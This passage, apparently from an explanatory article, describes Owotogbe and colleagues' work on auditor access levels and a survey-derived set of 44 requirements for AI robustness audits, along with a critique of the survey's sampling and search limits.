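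An outside auditor's conclusions would depend on what the hospital and the developer let the auditor see. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access is enough to measure sensitivity, and white-box access would also let the auditor run strong attacks. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, data, documents and the developer's own test results. An auditor with this access could check whether any test images had been in the training data. Such overlap would make the measured sensitivity unreliable.

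### What an audit should cover

Owotogbe and colleagues also tried to establish what any framework for robustness audits should require, whatever the system. They searched for research published from January 2019 to February 2026, found 2,890 records, and kept 74 after checking them for relevance and quality. From these they derived 43 requirements, which they asked practitioners to rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Valid responses came from 128 people, and 81.2% of their 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree".

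Several of the requirements specify what NIST's definition leaves open. An audit should state the claim, the boundary of the system, the kinds of disturbance and failure it covers, and its reasons for leaving others out. It should also define an acceptable result, record any effects on accuracy, fairness or cost, and be repeated when the data, users, attacks or model change. After two practitioners pointed out that nothing covered parts supplied by other companies, the team added a requirement to identify these parts and explain how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. This brought the final set to 44, though no one has rated the added requirement. It would help a company that builds on someone else's language model by requiring it to disclose what it could not check.

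The high level of agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The team invited 1,720 people, found mostly through robustness projects on GitHub and through LinkedIn, and 8.3% responded. People who work on robustness and choose to answer a long survey about it are likely to favour thorough audits. Some requirements are also hard to oppose, such as that audits be cost-effective and scalable. Respondents rated each requirement separately, so they did not have to choose between them as an organization with a limited budget would.

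The literature search was also limited to papers containing words such as "practitioner" or "developer" along with "interview" or "survey", because broader searches returned too many irrelevant papers. The team acknowledges that this could have excluded relevant studies. It probably left out much of the technical work on attacks and corruptions, which rarely includes interviews.

Nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit, so it is unknown whether they would help auditors find more problems or mainly produce longer reports. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same system with hidden faults, letting half of them use the requirements, and comparing how many faults each group finds and how long it takes.
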